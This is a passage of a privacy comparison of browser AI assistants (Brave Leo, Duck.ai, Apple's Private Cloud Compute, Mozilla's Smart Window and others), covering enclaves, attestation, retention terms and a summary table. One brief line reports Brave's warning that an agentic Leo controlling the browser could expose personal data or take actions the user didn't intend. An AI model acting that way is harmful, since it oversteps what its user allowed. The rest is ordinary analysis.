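Brave introduced secure hardware in two stages. In November 2025 it offered DeepSeek V3.1 on NEAR AI's machines to users of Nightly, the test version of its browser. Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency* explains that Brave itself checked the attestation and showed the user a green label. Users no longer had to trust NEAR AI, but they still had to trust Brave's report of the check.

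On 15 October 2026, Brave extended the protection to its ordinary release and changed how it works. *Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat*, a copy of the announcement on a Windows forum, describes the new arrangement. Before a prompt leaves the browser, the enclave must present a hardware-signed attestation of the model and code it is running. The browser then encrypts the prompt with Oblivious HTTP, the standard Mozilla uses for feedback reports. Brave's server forwards the encrypted prompt and hides the user's IP address from NEAR AI.

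Neither Brave nor NEAR AI can read the text. In Smart Window, both Mozilla's proxy and the model provider can.

The protection covers only GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Someone who switches to another model in the same menu goes back to relying on Brave's policy.

Brave is also testing a version of Leo that operates websites for the user. Brave calls this "inherently dangerous" because an assistant that controls the browser could expose personal data or take actions the user didn't intend. Encrypting the prompt doesn't reduce that risk.

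### DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai

Duck.ai is a chatbot available in DuckDuckGo's browser and as a website in any other. Like Mozilla, DuckDuckGo forwards prompts from its own IP address and relies on agreements with the providers, but it publishes much more about those agreements than Mozilla does.

DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, in a copy from 3 December 2026, names the company that receives the prompts for each model. All the providers agree to zero data retention and agree not to train on chats, but OpenAI and Anthropic may hold chats in short-term memory for up to an hour to save money and speed up replies. Anthropic may also keep chats when the law requires it or when necessary to combat malicious use.

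DuckDuckGo's free models include Mistral Small 4, the model Mozilla chose for Smart Window. DuckDuckGo sends the prompts to Mistral and lists no retention exceptions, not even a cache. Mistral therefore hosts the model on strict terms for at least one privacy-focused company, which makes it more likely that it does the same for Mozilla. Mozilla's contract may differ, but Mozilla could easily publish a similar list.

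DuckDuckGo's binding terms are weaker than its help page. Under the *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service*, updated on 16 November, providers must delete what they receive once they no longer need it to produce an answer, and "at most within 30 days", with limited exceptions for safety and legal compliance. For models with stronger protection, the policy refers users to a privacy message in each chat. The 30-day limit probably dates from an earlier version of the service, since an older DuckDuckGo page promised only that providers would delete saved chats within 30 days.

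DuckDuckGo at least sets an outer limit for providers in the document that users accept. Mozilla's Privacy Notice has none.

Two other Duck.ai models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, run in enclaves operated by the company Tinfoil. DuckDuckGo labels both models "zero provider visibility". Smart Window used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, until Mozilla replaced it with Mistral Small 4, so at least one of Smart Window's earlier models could be hosted this way.

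The label is narrower than Brave's claim for GLM because it rules out only Tinfoil reading the chat. When a user sends a message, DuckDuckGo's servers turn it into a list of numbers, find the most similar prompt in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and keep that public prompt as a record of what people ask about. DuckDuckGo discards the numbers immediately. It mentions no exception for the Tinfoil models, so its servers may also handle messages to those models in readable form.

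DuckDuckGo also sorts a random sample of messages into about 40 broad topics, such as coding or health. It discards the messages but stores each topic with details such as the hour, the model and the user's approximate country. Mozilla's telemetry has no field for the subject of a chat, so Mozilla collects less in this respect. But DuckDuckGo attaches no identifier to these records, while Firefox telemetry normally includes the client ID.

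The enclave's hardware protection also doesn't cover files uploaded to Tinfoil models. DuckDuckGo sends them outside the encrypted channel to a moderation company, which scans them for child sexual abuse material and keeps only flagged files.

DuckDuckGo chats stay on the device unless the user turns on Sync & Backup, which makes them available on several devices. DuckDuckGo then stores an encrypted copy that it can't read, and deletes it if the user doesn't open it for 18 months. The local copy may not last as long in other browsers. DuckDuckGo says that Safari, for example, deletes it if the user doesn't visit the site for seven days.

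### Apple's features in Safari

Apple groups Safari's several AI features under the name Apple Intelligence. Apple says Mac users can open a page in Safari's simplified Reader view and click Summarize. Apple (2026) also announced in June that users could describe a browser extension in words and have Safari create it. With iOS 27, the Passwords app can sign in to eligible websites and replace weak passwords, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27*.

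Apple's first protection is to keep requests on the device where possible. According to Apple, a small model determines whether the device can do the task alone. If not, the device sends the relevant data to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of secure servers. A laptop may therefore summarize a short article without sending it to a server, whereas Smart Window uses a server for every summary unless the user has connected a local model.

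Apple says that Private Cloud Compute uses data only to fulfil the user's request, keeps none of it afterwards and gives Apple no access to it. Apple does collect the approximate size of each request, the features used and the time taken. In a clause ConductAtlas recorded in July 2026, Apple says it doesn't link these records to the user's Apple Account.

Apple built the system so that a device can avoid servers running unpublished software. It combines remote attestation with a public log where Apple records a fingerprint of each version of the server software. According to Apple's 2024 description, the company can add entries to the log but can't remove or alter old ones without detection. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the log for the server's fingerprint. It encrypts the request only for servers whose fingerprints are listed, so other servers can't read it.

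If an Apple engineer installed server software that saved prompts, its fingerprint would not match any in the log, and devices would stop sending requests to that server. Apple could add the new fingerprint to the log, but researchers could then ask what the new version did. Firefox has no such check on Mozilla's proxy.

The log is useful only if people can examine the software behind each fingerprint. Apple says independent experts can do so. Under the 2024 design, Apple allowed itself up to 90 days to publish a version after logging it, so people might use the software before experts could inspect it.

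### Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines

In June 2026, Apple began moving some of this work outside its own data centers. Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that new Apple Intelligence features would run on Google Cloud, using Nvidia's chips. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of hardware protection: Nvidia's secure mode on the AI chips, Intel's secure mode on the main processors, and a Google chip called Titan that helps verify that the machine is genuine.

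The requirements for Apple's Private Cloud Compute are unchanged, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. They include "no privileged runtime access", meaning administrators have no special way into a running server, and "non-targetability", meaning an attacker shouldn't be able to single out one user's requests. Converge Digest reports that Apple uses relays and anonymous authentication to support non-targetability.

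Apple also added a pop-up for features that send data to Google's servers (Christoffel, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, July 2026). If Mistral runs Smart Window's model on Google Cloud, a contract restricts what Google may do with the prompts. Apple has a contract with Google too, but Apple's encryption is designed to keep the text unreadable even if Google breaks that contract.

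### Where secure hardware can fail

Attestation doesn't catch mistakes in the approved software. If the code has a flaw that leaks prompts, attestation will still confirm that the server is running the approved code.

Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the security researcher HD Moore recently planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Someone did, and OpenRouter, which Mozilla uses as its example of a remote custom endpoint, disconnected three providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves.

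Miller notes that enclave providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so one in three is far more than their share. Three companies are too few to support a general conclusion, and a disconnection doesn't show how a secret leaked, which might have happened before it reached the enclave. Still, the case is a good reason not to treat the word "enclave" on a product page as proof of privacy.

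The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, is also cautious about enclaves. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) argues that they don't resolve the conflict between AI features and encrypted messaging. Portnoy and Klosowski are concerned about messages between people, because the sender may never have agreed to involve an AI system. The same problem arises when a Smart Window user asks for a summary of a friend's email.

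Even with these weaknesses, a contract is not the safer choice, because a dishonest employee or an intruder can read prompts on an ordinary server without defeating any special hardware. The large AI companies are interested in this approach too. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, its term for running models this way.

### Smart Window compared with the three

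Smart Window requires a Mozilla account, which lets Mozilla connect each request to a person while handling it. People can use Brave's Leo and DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai for free without an account. For Leo's paid version, Brave issues "unlinkable tokens", which let subscribers prove they have paid without revealing who they are.

Mozilla could use a similar method to enforce its daily limits. One standard technique is the blind signature. In simplified form, the browser picks a random number *m* to serve as a pass and hides it with another random number *r*. It sends the server

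*x* = *m* · *r*ᵉ (mod *n*)

where *e* and *n* are public. The server signs this with its secret number *d*, which gives

*x*ᵈ = *m*ᵈ · *r* (mod *n*)

The browser divides by *r* and gets *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on a number the server has never seen. When the browser later uses the pass, the server can confirm the signature but can't tell which account received the pass. Mozilla could issue each account a fixed number of passes a day and require several for a long request. It could then use Oblivious HTTP for chats, but would find it harder to trace abuse to an account.

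DuckDuckGo names the company that hosts each of its models. Brave clearly names the host only for its encrypted model. Apple runs its own server software in its own data centers or Google's. Mozilla is the least informative of the four about hosting, because it lists the companies that made its models but not the ones that run them.

Of these assistants, only Smart Window has terms that describe automatically building a profile from ordinary browsing. Brave's Leo can search old tabs for a particular request, a Safari summary needs only the page, and DuckDuckGo says Duck.ai bases its answers on what the user submits. Turning off Memories in Smart Window removes most of this difference.

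Mozilla's promise about what its providers retain is about as strong as DuckDuckGo's, but DuckDuckGo publishes the exceptions. With the encrypted model in Brave's Leo and with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the operator shouldn't have any readable text to keep.

Apple uses attestation for every request to Private Cloud Compute, while Brave and DuckDuckGo use it for certain models. Smart Window users can inspect the browser's code but depend on contracts for everything that happens on a server. For someone asking about a blood test, this difference matters most because it determines whether a broken promise would expose what they typed.

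### Is Mozilla different from "most AI assistants"?

On its product page, Mozilla contrasts Smart Window, which doesn't keep chat transcripts, with "most AI assistants." The statement is fair because four of the seven other assistants compared here, including those from the biggest companies, save conversations by default. These are Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge, ChatGPT's extension and Comet. Leo, Duck.ai and Apple's Safari features don't save conversations by default.

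Smart Window is not unusually private among browsers that compete on privacy. Brave promised not to retain Leo chats well before Smart Window existed, and Brave, DuckDuckGo and Apple all now go further than Mozilla in at least some of their products. Mozilla compares Smart Window with products that have weaker privacy protections.

### All the assistants in one table

The table applies to someone who uses the default settings, sends no feedback and, where an account is required, has a personal one. "No term found" means that the terms discussed above don't cover that point. The dates are those of the terms, or of the copy used if the terms are undated.

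| Assistant and date of terms | Kept by the browser maker | Kept by the model provider | Training | Account link | Browsing history | Means of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Window (April–November 2026) | No chats; usage records, probably for 90 days | Nothing after answering; exceptions unpublished | No | Mozilla account, hidden from the provider | Searched on request; also used for Memories | Open browser code; contracts for servers |
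| Leo (undated notice; encryption from October 2026) | No chats; large prompts cached for minutes | Nothing readable with GLM 5.3 Flash; no separate term found for other providers | No | None for free use; unlinkable tokens for Premium | Matching tabs in tab history mode | Attestation for GLM 5.3 Flash; policy for other models |
| Duck.ai (November–December 2026) | No readable chats; anonymous topic records | Nothing after answering, except caches of up to an hour and Anthropic's legal and abuse exceptions; binding terms allow up to 30 days | No | None for free use | No term found | Attestation for Tinfoil models; contracts for others |
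| Apple Intelligence in Safari (June–July 2026) | No content; limited request records | Nothing after the request | No; data used only to respond | Request records not linked to Apple Account | No term found | Attestation and published server software |
| Gemini in Chrome (2026) | 18 months; page text "temporarily" | Google is the provider | Yes | Google account | Relevant addresses, when the user asks about earlier pages | Company policy |
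| Copilot in Edge (updated app terms, August 2026) | Until the user deletes the chat | No separate term found | No, for foundation models | Microsoft account | Used when relevant; permission required in some regions | Company policy |
| ChatGPT extension, which replaced Atlas (2026) | Until the user deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days | OpenAI is the provider | Yes | ChatGPT account | Only with permission each time | Company policy |
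| Comet (2025) | Saved in the account; no time limit found | No term found | Yes | Perplexity account | Stored on the device; relevant content sent for answers | Company policy |
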